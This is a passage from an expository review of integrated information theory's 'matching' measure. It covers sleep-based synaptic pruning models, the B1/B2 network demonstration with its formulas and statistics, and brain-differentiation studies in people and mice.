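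New memories also last better if they overlap with old ones. A neuron that already responds to A and B gains more from sleep after learning B and C than after learning E and F. A, B and C are often active together during sleep and protect one another, whereas A and B are active separately from E and F. This comparison is less secure than the others because the two neurons are in different worlds and, as Hashmi and colleagues point out, the highest possible matching depends on the world.

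### Lasting, frequent and caused

The simulated world is a table of probabilities and contains no causes. Hashmi and colleagues assume that suspicious coincidences come from the environment's causal structure, but the neuron would respond to a 9% coincidence the same way whatever produced it. In the main experiment, the real regularity is also 90 times as common as the accident during the day and 45 times as common at night, so the neuron was almost certain to favour it.

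The cycle is better described as separating lasting regularities from temporary ones. An accidental regularity that lasted a whole day would strengthen synapses as much as a real cause, but its effect would fade over later nights if it did not recur. This filter is useful because accidental regularities are less likely to recur than the effects of a stable process. However, it would also remove traces of a real but rare cause, such as the fungus that traps the worm.

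The wake rule depends on chemical signals that mark an event as salient, so the neuron could have learned a rare event if it was important. In the simulations, however, Hashmi and colleagues kept these signals high throughout the day. The neuron therefore learned from how often inputs coincided, and no input was more important to survival than any other.

The result depends even more on the assumption about sleep. A and B did not coincide more often than chance on the day of the main experiment, but they do at night because Hashmi and colleagues assume that the rest of the brain already reproduces the world's long-term regularities. The simulation shows how one neuron could benefit from a good internal model elsewhere in the brain, but not how the brain acquires that model. Real spontaneous activity may reproduce those regularities less reliably, as the conflicting recordings from ferrets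 and mice suggest.

The paper also simplifies feedback. If the feedforward and feedback signals in a pair always coincided, no pair would have just one active synapse, and the sleep rule would have nothing to weaken. The mismatches that cause pruning must therefore come from feedback that the paper does not model in detail.

Finally, the result concerns one neuron's selectivity, which is a form of tuning. Hashmi and colleagues count the neuron as a single distinction, so its synapses can change without changing the number of distinctions or how they relate. They argue that groups of neurons following such rules would form many distinctions in an environment with a rich causal structure, but they do not test that in this simulation.

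### Do synapses weaken during sleep?

Strong synapses tend to be large, so their size indicates their strength. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* (Cirelli and Tononi, 2020) summarises electron microscope studies of thousands of mouse synapses, which were smaller on average after sleep than after waking. In the motor and sensory cortex of adolescent mice, the area of contact between the two sides of a synapse was 18% smaller after sleep.

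Direct measurements of synaptic strength have produced different results. Cary and Turrigiano (2021), in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, recorded from the neurons of juvenile rats that had spent about four hours mostly in natural sleep or mostly awake. Synaptic strength in the visual and prefrontal cortex did not differ between the two conditions. In living rats, the visual cortex's response to signals from the thalamus, which relays input from the eyes, changed by less than 2% across periods of sleep or waking. These results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because Tononi and Cirelli (2012), in *Time to Be SHY?*, argue that it should apply even more strongly during development, when new synapses form rapidly.

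Two studies found opposite effects of sleep deprivation on SV2A, a protein on the small sacs of chemical transmitter inside synapses. Elmenhorst, Foerges and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A*, scanned 20 people before and after a night without sleep. The SV2A signal rose by about 2–6%, while it hardly changed in 20 people who slept normally. Ma, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, scanned mice. After sleep deprivation the signal fell by more than 20% in most of the regions they scanned, although it also drifted down in mice that slept normally. Yet the density of spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, tended to rise after deprivation, as the hypothesis predicts. SV2A occurs in both excitatory and inhibitory synapses and doesn't measure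 their strength, so neither set of scans settles the question.

The effect of sleep may also depend on how active the neurons were during waking. Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, simulated neurons with several learning rules. Under the usual rules, which strengthen connections between neurons that fire together, sleep-like bursts made synapses stronger than wake-like firing at the same average rate did. Synapses were weaker in sleep if waking activity was high enough, or if the learning rules were reversed. Hashmi and colleagues avoid the strengthening by giving their neuron a separate rule for sleep. The conflicting experiments make more sense if sleep weakens synapses in some circuits, especially after an eventful time awake, but not throughout the brain.

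### Which synapses keep their strength?

Even where sleep weakens synapses, it helps a brain fit its environment only if it spares the right ones. *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* (Miyamoto, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) tested this in the motor cortex of 12 adult mice. The researchers attached a fluorescent label to receptors that strengthen synapses and followed 1,530 spines. The mice learned to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Half were then free to sleep, while the researchers kept the others awake for about seven hours.

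About one spine in seven gained a lot of receptor during training. These spines lost a little of it afterwards whether or not the mouse slept. The remaining spines weakened only in the mice that slept, which left the strengthened spines relatively stronger. Mice whose spines weakened more tended to run better the next day. As in the simulated neuron, the benefit seems to come from weakening other connections rather than further strengthening the useful ones.

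This is the best experimental support for selective weakening, but the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Miyamoto and colleagues also could not confirm that the strengthened spines stored the new skill. The wheel was a real and repeated part of the mice's surroundings, and the experiment included no accidental pairing, so it does not show that sleep removes accidental associations while keeping real ones.

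Other evidence suggests that sleep also builds connections. The review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes an experiment in which mice that slept after learning a movement grew new spines on particular branches of their neurons. The growth depended on cells that had been active during the task becoming active again during sleep. In Hashmi and colleagues' model, strengthening connections during sleep is harmful because it reinforces accidental pairs, but it might do little harm if the reactivation is accurate enough.

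Weakening synapses may not require sleep, either. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, used light to make patches of cortex alternate between activity and silence, as they do in deep sleep, while the mice stayed awake. Half an hour of this reduced chemical markers of synaptic strength. In another test, mice explored a floor with one texture and had to recognise a new texture the next day. Mice kept awake for the first hour after exploring did worse than mice that were free to sleep, but mice kept awake with the sleep-like activity during that hour did as well as those free to sleep. This does not contradict the model, which predicts that weakening synapses by day damages older memories that the day's events do not reactivate. The experiment tested only a recent memory.

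## Two small networks and how matching is calculated

Hashmi and colleagues measured matching in a single neuron as the difference between two firing rates. A network can respond to a stimulus in many more ways, so a measure of how well it fits its environment has to cover the interactions among all its units. Tononi and the neuroscientists Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed one in *A Complexity Measure for Selective Matching of Signals by the Brain* (1996), eight years before Tononi set out IIT. Calculating their measure, matching complexity, requires only correlations, while the current measure, from Mayner and colleagues, also requires knowing how the units affect one another.

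### Matching complexity

Matching complexity builds on neural complexity, which *A measure for brain complexity* (1994) introduced to describe brains whose areas are specialised but work together. To calculate neural complexity, an investigator divides a network into two parts and works out how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the other. This reduction, in bits, is their mutual information. For a network $X$ of $n$ units,

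$$C_N(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{n/2}\big\langle MI(X_j^k;\,X-X_j^k)\big\rangle$$

where $X_j^k$ is one group of $k$ units, $X-X_j^k$ is the rest of the network, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all groups of that size. In words, neural complexity is the average mutual information between a group and the rest, added up over every group size from one unit to half the network.

Four on/off units, A to D, are each on half the time. If they are independent, their neural complexity is zero. If all four are always in the same state, any group shares 1 bit with the rest, so adding the averages for groups of one and groups of two gives 2 bits. If A always agrees with B, and C with D, but the two pairs are independent, each single unit shares 1 bit with the rest. Of the six groups of two, four share 2 bits with the rest and two share nothing, which averages 1.33, so the total is 2.33 bits. *Using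 Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics of the human connectome* describes the general rule that neural complexity tends to be low when units are independent or highly dependent, and high when small groups are roughly independent but larger ones increasingly depend on one another.

Matching complexity is the change in neural complexity that input brings about, beyond what the input contributes directly:

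$$C_M = C_{\text{total}} - C_{\text{intrinsic}} - C_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

Here $C_{\text{total}}$ is the network's neural complexity while it receives input, $C_{\text{intrinsic}}$ is its neural complexity in isolation, and $C_{\text{extrinsic}}$ is the part that comes directly from the input. Suppose a network's complexity is 5 bits in isolation and 9 bits with input, and the input directly supplies 1 of those 9 bits. Its matching complexity is then $9 - 5 - 1 = 3$ bits. These 3 bits come from interactions that the input sets off and the network's own connections amplify. If the same input had raised the total to only 6 bits, matching complexity would be zero.

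Tononi, Sporns and Edelman tested matching complexity on a simulated area of cortex. It was low when the connections within the area were random, and high after the researchers changed them to amplify the correlations that the input strengthened. So the measure responded to the fit between a network's wiring and the statistics of its input.

Matching complexity relies on correlations, which do not show which units affect one another. Another problem appears in the four-unit example, where the arrangement with the highest neural complexity consists of two independent pairs. Neural complexity averages over all divisions of the system, so the division between the pairs lowers the score only a little. IIT uses the division that makes the least difference, and would treat the pairs as two separate systems.

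In the doctoral dissertation *Integrated Information Theory: Theoretical Developments & Empirical Applications*, Mayner (2023) explains that earlier measures used statistical dependencies in a system's observed activity and averaged over many states, whereas IIT uses the effects of interventions and gives values for a particular state. Mayner and colleagues suggest that mutual information, which measures statistical dependence, could still give an "extrinsic" matching score for computers, whose organisation, in their view, can't support a rich cause-effect structure.

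### Networks B1 and B2

The demonstration uses two hand-wired networks, B1 and B2. Each has 13 on/off units in three levels and receives input from a row of eight sensors, its sensory interface. The bottom level has eight units, A to H, one for each sensor. The middle level has four detectors, I to L, each of which receives input from five neighbouring bottom units: I from A to E, J from B to F, and so on. The top level has one unit, M, which tends to switch on when at least one detector is on.

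The networks differ only in the patterns that switch on their detectors. If 1 means on and 0 means off, a detector in B1 responds to 01110, 01100 and 00110, which are "segments" of two or three neighbouring units that are on, with off units on both sides. A detector in B2 responds to 01110 and 00100, which Mayner and colleagues call "centred odd" patterns because an odd number of units is on in the middle. A detector switches on at least 99% of the time when one of its patterns is present. No detector responds to a pair or triple at the end of the row, because there is no off unit beyond it.

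Signals also travel sideways between neighbouring bottom units and down from M to all the units below it, and every unit affects itself. These connections support a unit's current state, so an active neighbour helps an active unit stay on and an inactive unit stay off. Their strength depends on the states at both ends. A connection between two active units is three times as strong as the same connection from an inactive unit to an active one. Mayner and colleagues compare this to brief changes in the strength of synapses and think of each unit as a small circuit rather than a single neuron.

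Each stimulus stays constant for five time steps so that its effects have time to reach the top of the network. This also keeps the calculation manageable. The eight sensors have 256 possible states, but if they could change at every step, there would be about a trillion possible five-step sequences.

### What the stimulus triggered

The triggering coefficient compares $p$, the probability of a set of units' state given the stimulus, with $q$, its average probability over all 256 stimuli. The first step towards it is the set's connectedness,

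$$c=\log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

or zero if the stimulus makes the state less likely. In words, it is the number of times the stimulus doubles the probability of the state. Because every stimulus counts equally, however common it is in the environment, Mayner and colleagues regard connectedness as a causal measure and not a correlational one.

Large sets of units tend to have higher connectedness because each of their joint states is less probable. If a bottom unit copied its sensor perfectly, its state would have a $q$ of one half and a connectedness of 1 bit. Three such units together would have a $q$ of one eighth and a connectedness of 3 bits, although the stimulus would determine the state completely in both cases. The triggering coefficient removes this difference by dividing connectedness by its largest possible value, $\log_2(1/q)$, so it is 1 in both cases.

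In one example, the stimulus is 01110011. Units B, C and D form a segment, so in B1 the detector I and the top unit M switch on. The last two active sensors are at the end of the row and activate no detector. M has a connectedness of 0.994 and a triggering coefficient of 0.830, from which we can recover both probabilities. Dividing the first number by the second gives $\log_2(1/q)\approx 1.198$, so

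$$q=2^{-1.198}\approx 0.44 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p=0.44\times 2^{0.994}\approx 0.87$$

The stimulus therefore makes M almost twice as likely to be on as it is on average. The average is surprisingly high, since only 83 of the 256 stimuli (32%) contain a segment that a detector can respond to. Noise and M's tendency to stay on probably explain the difference, because the calculation averages over all the states the network could have been in when the stimulus arrived.

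The triggering coefficient also reflects connections within the network. The stimulus switched on sensors B, C and D in the same way, but C has a higher coefficient because both of its neighbours are on and support it strongly, while B and D each have one neighbour that is off.

### Adding up what one stimulus triggers

A set of units that a stimulus has triggered need not contribute anything to the cause-effect structure. Perceptual richness therefore combines the triggering coefficient with integrated information:

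$$\mathcal{P}=\sum_{d} t_d\,\varphi_d+\sum_{r} t_r\,\varphi_r$$

The first sum covers every distinction $d$ in the network's current state, and the second covers every relation $r$. Each distinction or relation contributes its integrated information $\varphi$ multiplied by its triggering coefficient. A relation's coefficient is the average coefficient of the distinctions it binds. Perceptual richness is therefore the amount of cause-effect structure, with each part weighted by how much the stimulus triggered it.

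Suppose a structure has two distinctions and one relation between them. One distinction has an integrated information of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.8, and the other has 0.4 and 0.2. The relation has an integrated information of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Perceptual richness is then 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.63, out of a total of 1.2 for the whole structure.

The two totals can be very different. When B1 was disconnected from its sensors and all its units were off, Mayner and colleagues found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a total integrated information of 404.44. They compare this condition to dreaming. Perceptual richness in this condition is zero because no stimulus triggered any of the structure.

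Relations can make up most of a unit's contribution. When the stimulus 01110011 had switched on detector I, the structure attributable to I (its own distinction and its share of the relations involving it) was 8.88, of which 8.79 came from relations. Many other sets of units have an effect on I, and these effects overlap with one another and with I's effect on itself. A connection can therefore affect the score much more through the relations it creates than through any single distinction.

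All these totals are partial, because thirteen units form 8,191 possible sets, too many to analyse in full along with their relations. Mayner and colleagues analysed only the single units, the unbroken runs of bottom units, the combinations of detectors, and sets of up to three units that spanned different levels. They included only relations among at most three distinctions. They also assumed, without testing, that each network belongs to a complex. If a network did not, then according to IIT these structures would not exist for it at all.

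### From one stimulus to a sequence

A network could respond richly to every stimulus but in nearly the same way each time. To measure variety as well as richness, Mayner and colleagues pool the structures that a sequence of stimuli triggers and count each distinction or relation once. For example, leaving relations aside, two stimuli might trigger three distinctions between them. Each distinction's value for a given stimulus is its integrated information multiplied by its triggering coefficient.

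| Distinction | First stimulus | Second stimulus | Counted in the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.3 | absent | 0.3 |
| Z | absent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Adding the two totals would give 1.4 and count X twice. The union gives 1.0, because X counts once, at its higher value. If the second stimulus had triggered exactly the same structure as the first, the union would have stayed at 0.7, and repeating that stimulus would not have raised it. Without this rule, the score would grow with the length of the sequence even if nothing new happened in the network.

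The pooled total is perceptual differentiation. For stimuli $x_1$ to $x_k$,

$$\mathcal{D}_p=\sum_{c}\ \max_{i}\ v(x_i,c)$$

where $c$ now stands for a distinction or relation that appears in at least one of the structures, and $v(x_i,c)$ is its integrated information multiplied by its triggering coefficient for stimulus $x_i$. In words, it adds up the highest value that each distinct part of the structures reached during the sequence. Mayner and colleagues chose this formula because it is simple enough to illustrate the idea, and they accept that there are other reasonable ways to measure diversity.

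### Subtracting the response to noise

High perceptual differentiation alone does not show that a network fits its environment, since some networks might respond richly to almost anything. Matching therefore subtracts the perceptual differentiation that random stimuli trigger:

$$\text{matching}=\max_{a<b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}_p(\text{environment})-\mathcal{D}_p(\text{noise})\big]$$

Both terms cover the part of the sequence from stimulus $a$ to stimulus $b$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, which is the average over many possible sequences. Matching is the largest average amount by which the term for the environment's stimuli exceeds the term for the same number of random stimuli, over any unbroken stretch of the sequence.

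The formula takes the maximum difference across sequence lengths because random stimuli eventually trigger about as much as stimuli from the environment. With eight sensors, a random sequence needs about 1,570 stimuli on average to include all 256 possible ones. By then it has triggered nearly everything that any stimulus can trigger, so a comparison made only at that length could miss an earlier difference. The problem hardly arises with more sensors. Twenty sensors have more than a million possible states, far more than any practical experiment could present.

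Mayner's dissertation contains an earlier version of this work that defines two kinds of matching, one for single stimuli and one for sequences. The first kind compares how much structure one stimulus from the environment triggers with how much one random stimulus triggers. It would give a high score to a network that had the same elaborate response to every stimulus common in its environment. The later definition covers only sequences, so a network needs different responses to different stimuli to score well.

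### One pattern of activity, two structures

B1 and B2 can respond identically to a stimulus and still have different cause-effect structures. One such stimulus contains 01110, which switches on detector I in both networks. But if an investigator switched off some of the units below it, the wiring would make the two detectors respond differently. The table shows what each detector's input would make it do, leaving out noise and feedback.

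| State of A to E | Detector I in B1 | Detector I in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 01110, as triggered | on | on |
| 00110, with B switched off | on | off |
| 01100, with D switched off | on | off |
| 00100, with B and D switched off | off | on |

In B2, switching off B alone removes the reason for I to be on, but in B1 it makes no difference unless D is off too. So B affects I differently in the two networks, even though B and I are on in both.

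The present state of the detector, I, also constrains the past differently in the two networks. Ignoring noise, if I is on in B1, at least one of B and D must have been on, whereas if I is on in B2, B and D must have been both on or both off. Mayner and colleagues found that the cause-effect structures differed most in the parts belonging to I and M. They conclude that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment, that B2 interprets it as a centred odd pattern, and that activity has no meaning in itself.

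The conclusion about meaning depends on accepting IIT, but the causal difference does not. Anyone who could set the units' states would find it.

### Two environments and 32 trials

Mayner and colleagues built an environment to suit each network. In E1, one generator switches on three neighbouring sensors with a probability of 0.6, and another switches on two neighbouring sensors with a probability of 0.9. E2 has the same generator of triples, but its other generator switches on a single sensor, again with a probability of 0.9. The generators choose their positions at random. In both environments, each sensor also has a 5% chance of switching on by itself. (Two further environments, one with overlapping pairs and one of pure noise, served to discuss representation.)

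Triples occur in both environments, and both networks can detect them, so the difference in fit comes from each environment's other generator. B1 responds to pairs, which are common in E1, and B2 responds to single points, which are common in E2. Neither network detects its patterns every time, because in each environment both generators are active together for 54% of stimuli, and their outputs can merge into a longer row that no detector responds to.

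Each trial was a sequence of four stimuli, and each combination of network and environment had 32 trials. The baseline used sequences of four random stimuli. On average, 1.3 of every four random stimuli contain a pattern that B1's detectors respond to, and about one in four contains a pattern for B2. An environment therefore raises matching only if it triggers more varied structure in the networks than random stimuli do.

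B1 had the higher matching in E1, and B2 had the higher matching in E2. All four paired comparisons went in the expected direction. An analysis of variance, which separates the effects of the network, the environment and their combination, showed a clear interaction between network and environment (F(1,124) = 20.23, p < 0.001). Neither the network nor the environment had a significant effect by itself. Matching therefore depended on which network was paired with which environment, rather than on B1 being a richer network or E1 a more stimulating place.

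| Higher matching | Lower matching | p |
|---|---|---|
| B1 in E1 | B1 in E2 | 0.002 |
| B1 in E1 | B2 in E1 | 0.008 |
| B2 in E2 | B1 in E2 | 0.012 |
| B2 in E2 | B2 in E1 | 0.044 |

The last comparison is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but this matters less than it would in an animal experiment. Anyone can run more trials of a simulation, and with enough trials even a tiny difference becomes significant. The pattern across all four combinations is more informative than any single p-value.

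Mayner and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, the patterns a network is tuned to occur more often in its own environment. Second, those patterns trigger richer structures because they activate the detectors and the top unit, while stimuli without such a pattern mostly affect only the bottom level. Third, the structures they trigger differ more from one another, since a segment at the left of the row activates a different detector from one further right.

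### Fit without adaptation

Mayner and colleagues list four conditions for high matching. The system must be a large complex, the environment must contain rich and varied causal processes, the system must be strongly connected to it, and the system's internal organisation must have adapted to that environment. Only the last condition concerns adaptation, so a big brain could have higher matching than a small one even if both were equally well adapted.

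The demonstration deals with this sensibly by giving B1 and B2 the same number of units, the same layout and the same connections to their sensors. The networks differ only in the patterns that their detectors respond to, so that difference is the obvious explanation when each does better than the other in the environment designed for it. The test therefore shows that, for these two networks, the formula can pick out the better fit between wiring and environment. This was not guaranteed, because a measure that adds up thousands of relations might easily have depended on something else.

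Mayner and colleagues chose which patterns the detectors would respond to and then made generators that produce those patterns, so this example does not show that adaptation produces high matching. The networks also have no motors and do not benefit from detecting a segment, so the generators in E1 have no importance for B1 beyond being common. The results would have been the same if detecting segments had been harmful.

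Two other simulations come closer to adaptation, but both used different measures. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman changed the connections in their simulated cortex, and its matching complexity rose. Hashmi and colleagues simulated only one neuron, which reached higher matching after a day of learning and a night of sleep.

A direct test would start with randomly connected networks, let some learn or evolve in E1 and others in E2, and see whether each group developed higher matching in its own environment. If only triples mattered for the task, and not pairs, the test could also show whether matching follows what is important or only what is frequent. The experiment would need animats with a wider row of sensors than the ones that catch falling blocks. Those animats have a measurable fitness and networks small enough to analyse, but their two sensors allow only four possible stimuli, all of which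 turn up within about eight random stimuli on average. The environment therefore has very little room to score higher than noise.

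## Brain responses to films, scrambled films and visual noise

Calculating matching requires knowing how a network would move from each possible state to the next. B1 and B2 each have 13 units and therefore 8,192 possible states. If each of the worm's 302 neurons were either on or off, its nervous system would have about $8 \times 10^{90}$ possible states. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so nobody can calculate matching for it.

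Researchers instead measure neurophysiological differentiation, the diversity of recorded brain activity. Mayner and colleagues argue that as long as the wiring stays the same, diverse activity generally goes with diverse cause-effect structures, though not in strict proportion. Mayner's dissertation also cites a 2016 proof by William Marshall and colleagues that the diversity of a system's states sets an upper limit on its average integrated information. A system with high integrated information must therefore have diverse activity, but diverse activity doesn't guarantee high integrated information. For example, a television's pixels go through many different states during a film, yet no pixel affects any other. Mayner considers differentiation a reasonable substitute in an intact cortex because the parts of the cortex are densely connected.

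Even there, a substitute measure based on recorded activity gives B1 and B2 the same score when they respond identically to a stimulus, although their cause-effect structures differ.

### Two ways to measure diversity

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a sequence is to compress. A computer reads the sequence from the left and cuts it into pieces. Each piece continues for as long as it repeats something earlier, and ends at the first digit that breaks the repetition. Suppose a patch of cortex is active (1) or inactive (0) at twelve successive moments:

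- 010101010101 splits into 0, 1 and 0101010101, because everything after the first two digits repeats them. Its complexity is 3.
- 001101110010 splits into 0, 01, 10, 111 and 0010. Its complexity is 5.

The patch is active half the time in both cases, so its average activity and the entropy of its states are the same, and only the order differs. This matters because a picture that alternates with a black screen can produce a lot of activity but only two patterns. For a whole brain, the computer applies the same idea to a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment.

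The other common method treats each state of the brain as a point and measures how far apart the points are. If two neurons fire at rates of (1, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 6) in three successive periods, the distances between the states are 3, 4 and 5, so the mean and median distance are both 4. If both neurons fired twice as fast throughout, the mean and median would double to 8, although the activity would be no more varied. Researchers who use distance measures therefore need to check that stronger responses do not explain the result.

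### A Chaplin film and television noise

Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, scanned six people while they watched four minutes of Charlie Chaplin's silent film *City Lights*, a version with its four-second segments in random order, and "TV noise" made by shuffling the pixels within each frame. The researchers describe the film as a sample of the causal structure to which people have adapted, and the noise as a sample with no trace of that structure. Comparing responses to the film and the noise is therefore a rough version of matching, which also subtracts the response to random stimuli.

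Each person saw each version 30 times, which took about seven hours of scanning. For every moment, the researchers marked the voxels (small blocks of brain) whose activity differed consistently from a baseline across the 30 viewings. This removed most of the activity that the stimulus had not triggered. They then calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the result. The brain scores in the table are averages, taken after scaling each person's highest score to 1.

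| | Film | Scrambled film | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the images themselves | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Brain activity, compared with a black screen | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.593 |
| Brain activity, compared with the session's average | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.051 |

Ranking the stimuli by how varied their images were gives the opposite order to ranking them by how varied the brain activity was, so the brain activity did not simply reflect the variety on the screen. With the session's average as the baseline, all six people had the highest score for the film and the lowest for noise. With the black screen as the baseline, one person scored slightly higher for the scrambled film than for the original. When the researchers counted only increases in activity, another person scored lowest for the original film. Boly and colleagues report no significance test for these scores.

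The difference between film and noise is hard to interpret because noise activated much less of the brain. In a separate session, the film significantly activated 907 voxels across the group and noise only 104, which limits how many could vary in response to noise. The scrambled film is a better comparison because it contained the same frames and activated 947 voxels, and no voxel responded significantly differently to the two films. But blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond, which blurs rapid changes. Scrambling the film every four seconds breaks up its slow changes, such as a long scene in one place, which alone could make the measured activity less varied.

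Boly and colleagues also estimated how much the brain's regions worked together. Neural complexity, the quantity on which matching complexity is based, was significantly higher for the film than for the scrambled film, and higher for both than for noise. An approximate measure of integrated information was ordered the same way. The differences were only a few per cent for integrated information and up to about 12% for neural complexity. The researchers warn that both estimates use only a tiny sample of the possible ways to divide the brain.

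### Images that people can tell apart

Scalp electrodes track brain activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017), in *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, used them to record from nine men viewing 340 images for one second each. The images were divided into ten categories. Seven showed natural subjects, such as animals, food and sports. The other three contained coloured noise, overlapping discs, and phase-scrambled photographs, which keep the original balance of coarse and fine detail but lose the objects. The researchers measured a category's differentiation as the average distance between the responses to its images, across 257 channels and the first 800 milliseconds.

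Natural categories had significantly higher differentiation than artificial ones across the group, and in six of the nine men individually. The difference first appeared about 110 milliseconds after the image, at electrodes towards the back of the head. Average response size did not differ between natural and artificial images at that point, so stronger responses can't explain the early effect. A later difference, from about 385 milliseconds, came with larger responses.

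The men also rated how distinct the images within each category seemed. Categories with higher ratings had higher differentiation. Ratings of high-level features, such as a person's age, still predicted differentiation after the researchers accounted for ratings of low-level features, such as hair colour. Differences in brightness and contrast among the images also predicted differentiation, but they did not explain the whole gap between natural and artificial categories.

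A few minutes' exposure to particular pictures had no measurable effect on differentiation. Before the experiment, each man saw 20 of the natural images at least 15 times, and these produced no more or less differentiation than new images. The familiarity of an image's subject didn't matter either. An outline shown beforehand, which made the image predictable, did lower differentiation, but at different electrodes from the main effect. Learning a new kind of object might take much longer than this brief exposure.

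In 2018 Mensen and colleagues extended the method to continuous video clips. As Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons*, differentiation was higher for clips that people judged more meaningful. The measure is therefore a plausible guide to how meaningful people find a film, but a film can be meaningful to someone without containing anything that matters for survival.

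### Nine mice and two areas

In their 2022 study, Mayner and colleagues looked for the cells behind this effect. They used mice with neurons that fluoresce when active, and recorded from cortical layers 2/3, 4 and 5 in five visual areas. Nine mice watched twelve 30-second clips, ten times each, over 45 sessions. The main comparison was between two natural clips and three phase-scrambled versions of them. One natural clip showed movement through undergrowth at ground level, and the other combined scenes of mice, a snake, a cat and undergrowth.

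The researchers divided each response into 30 one-second periods and measured how strongly each cell's activity fluctuated at different frequencies in each period. Differentiation was the median distance between the resulting 30 states. The natural clips raised differentiation in layer 2/3 but not in layers 4 or 5, and in areas AL and AM but not in the other three areas, which included the primary visual cortex. All six sessions in layer 2/3 of AL and AM showed a significant difference. Only three of the other 38 usable sessions did, and about two would be expected by chance.

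The positive result is thus consistent but narrow. It also comes from very few animals, because each layer required a different strain of mouse and the researchers used three mice of each strain. The effect was medium to large within sessions, but only about a third of a standard deviation when all six sessions were pooled, because scores varied so much between sessions.

Decoding the activity in most layers and areas revealed whether a mouse was watching a natural or a scrambled clip. Most of the visual cortex therefore carried information about the difference without responding more diversely to the natural clips. Mayner and colleagues suggest that differentiation may identify activity that the brain uses, whereas decoding also detects information that has no function. Their experiment did not test this, because the mice watched the clips without performing a task.

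They also compared five natural clips with one another, using all the layers and areas. The snake clip produced more differentiation than the clips of crickets, other mice or a man writing. Laboratory mice see other mice far more often than snakes, which hints that differentiation may depend more on how important a sight is to the animal than on how common it is. The mice had seen different footage of snakes, crickets and mice during the previous week, which makes novelty a less likely explanation. But there was only one clip of each kind and no scrambled version of the snake clip, so the snake's movements may simply have driven the cells in more varied ways.

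### Electrodes give a different map

*A survey of neurophysiological differentiation across mouse visual brain areas and timescales* (Gandhi, Mayner and colleagues, 2023) analysed electrode recordings from 58 mice. Electrodes detect individual spikes, while fluorescence mainly reveals bursts of them. The mice saw a grey screen, flashes, small patches, striped patterns called gratings, films, and films with their frames in random order. The researchers ranked these by how meaningful they were likely to be to a mouse, with natural films highest.

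Over periods of 300 milliseconds, films produced the most differentiation in the visual cortex as a whole and in most of its areas. Gratings produced less, although they were more varied as images. However, the details conflict with the earlier study. Gratings produced more differentiation than films in AM, one of the two areas where Mayner and colleagues had found their effect. In layer 2/3 of the higher visual areas, films often produced less differentiation than other stimuli, and shuffled films tended to produce more. Layers 4 and 5, which had shown no effect in the earlier study, followed the expected order.

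One study compared films with phase-scrambled copies and the other compared them with gratings and flashes, so neither directly replicates the other. The recording technique may matter too. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* examines differences between fluorescence and electrode recordings from mice that saw the same stimuli. Until someone uses both techniques with the same clips, the finding that natural films produce higher differentiation across much of the visual cortex is better supported than any claim about a particular layer.

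The result also depends on the time scale. When Gandhi and colleagues used periods of 30 milliseconds, differentiation followed the variety of the images themselves in every visual area. They preferred 300 milliseconds because human experience seems to change on about that time scale. This choice is reasonable, but it is based on research on people, and nothing in the recordings showed that this scale was special. For groups of neurons, differentiation kept rising as the periods became shorter, down to the shortest the researchers could test.

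A blank grey screen produced more differentiation than flashes or small patches in some areas, including the primary visual cortex. A screen that never changes can't trigger varied responses, so this differentiation must come from the mouse's spontaneous activity. Matching would exclude this activity. Boly and colleagues removed most of it by combining 30 viewings, but both mouse studies measured single viewings and left it in. The hippocampus, which is not a visual area, had higher differentiation than the visual cortex, but its differentiation was unrelated to how meaningful the stimulus was.

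Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether differentiation depends on the animal noticing a stimulus. Twenty-four thirsty mice watched a series of images and received water if they licked a spout when the image changed. In the first 300 milliseconds, the visual cortex as a whole had higher differentiation when a mouse detected the change than when it missed it, though individual areas mostly showed no significant difference. A strength of this comparison is that it keeps the images similar. But the 300 milliseconds include the mouse's reaction time, and facial movements are known to drive much of the activity in a mouse's visual cortex, so preparing to lick could account for part of the difference.

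### Arousal, eye movements and image statistics

A good film keeps people alert, gives them things to look at and has more structure than noise. Each of these factors could make brain activity more diverse, even in a brain that had not adapted to what the film shows. The table shows how each study dealt with them.

| Study | Arousal and attention | Eye movements | Low-level image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
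| Boly and colleagues | Checked that people stayed alert | Recorded but not reported | Same frames in the scrambled film; noise keeps only the pixel values |
| Mensen and colleagues | Tested novelty, familiarity and predictability | Fixed gaze; removed eye signals | Three artificial categories and a statistical adjustment |
| Mayner and colleagues | Adjusted for running and pupil size | No analysis of gaze | Phase-scrambled copies |
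| Gandhi and colleagues | Compared running with resting | No analysis of gaze | Compared with the variety of the images |

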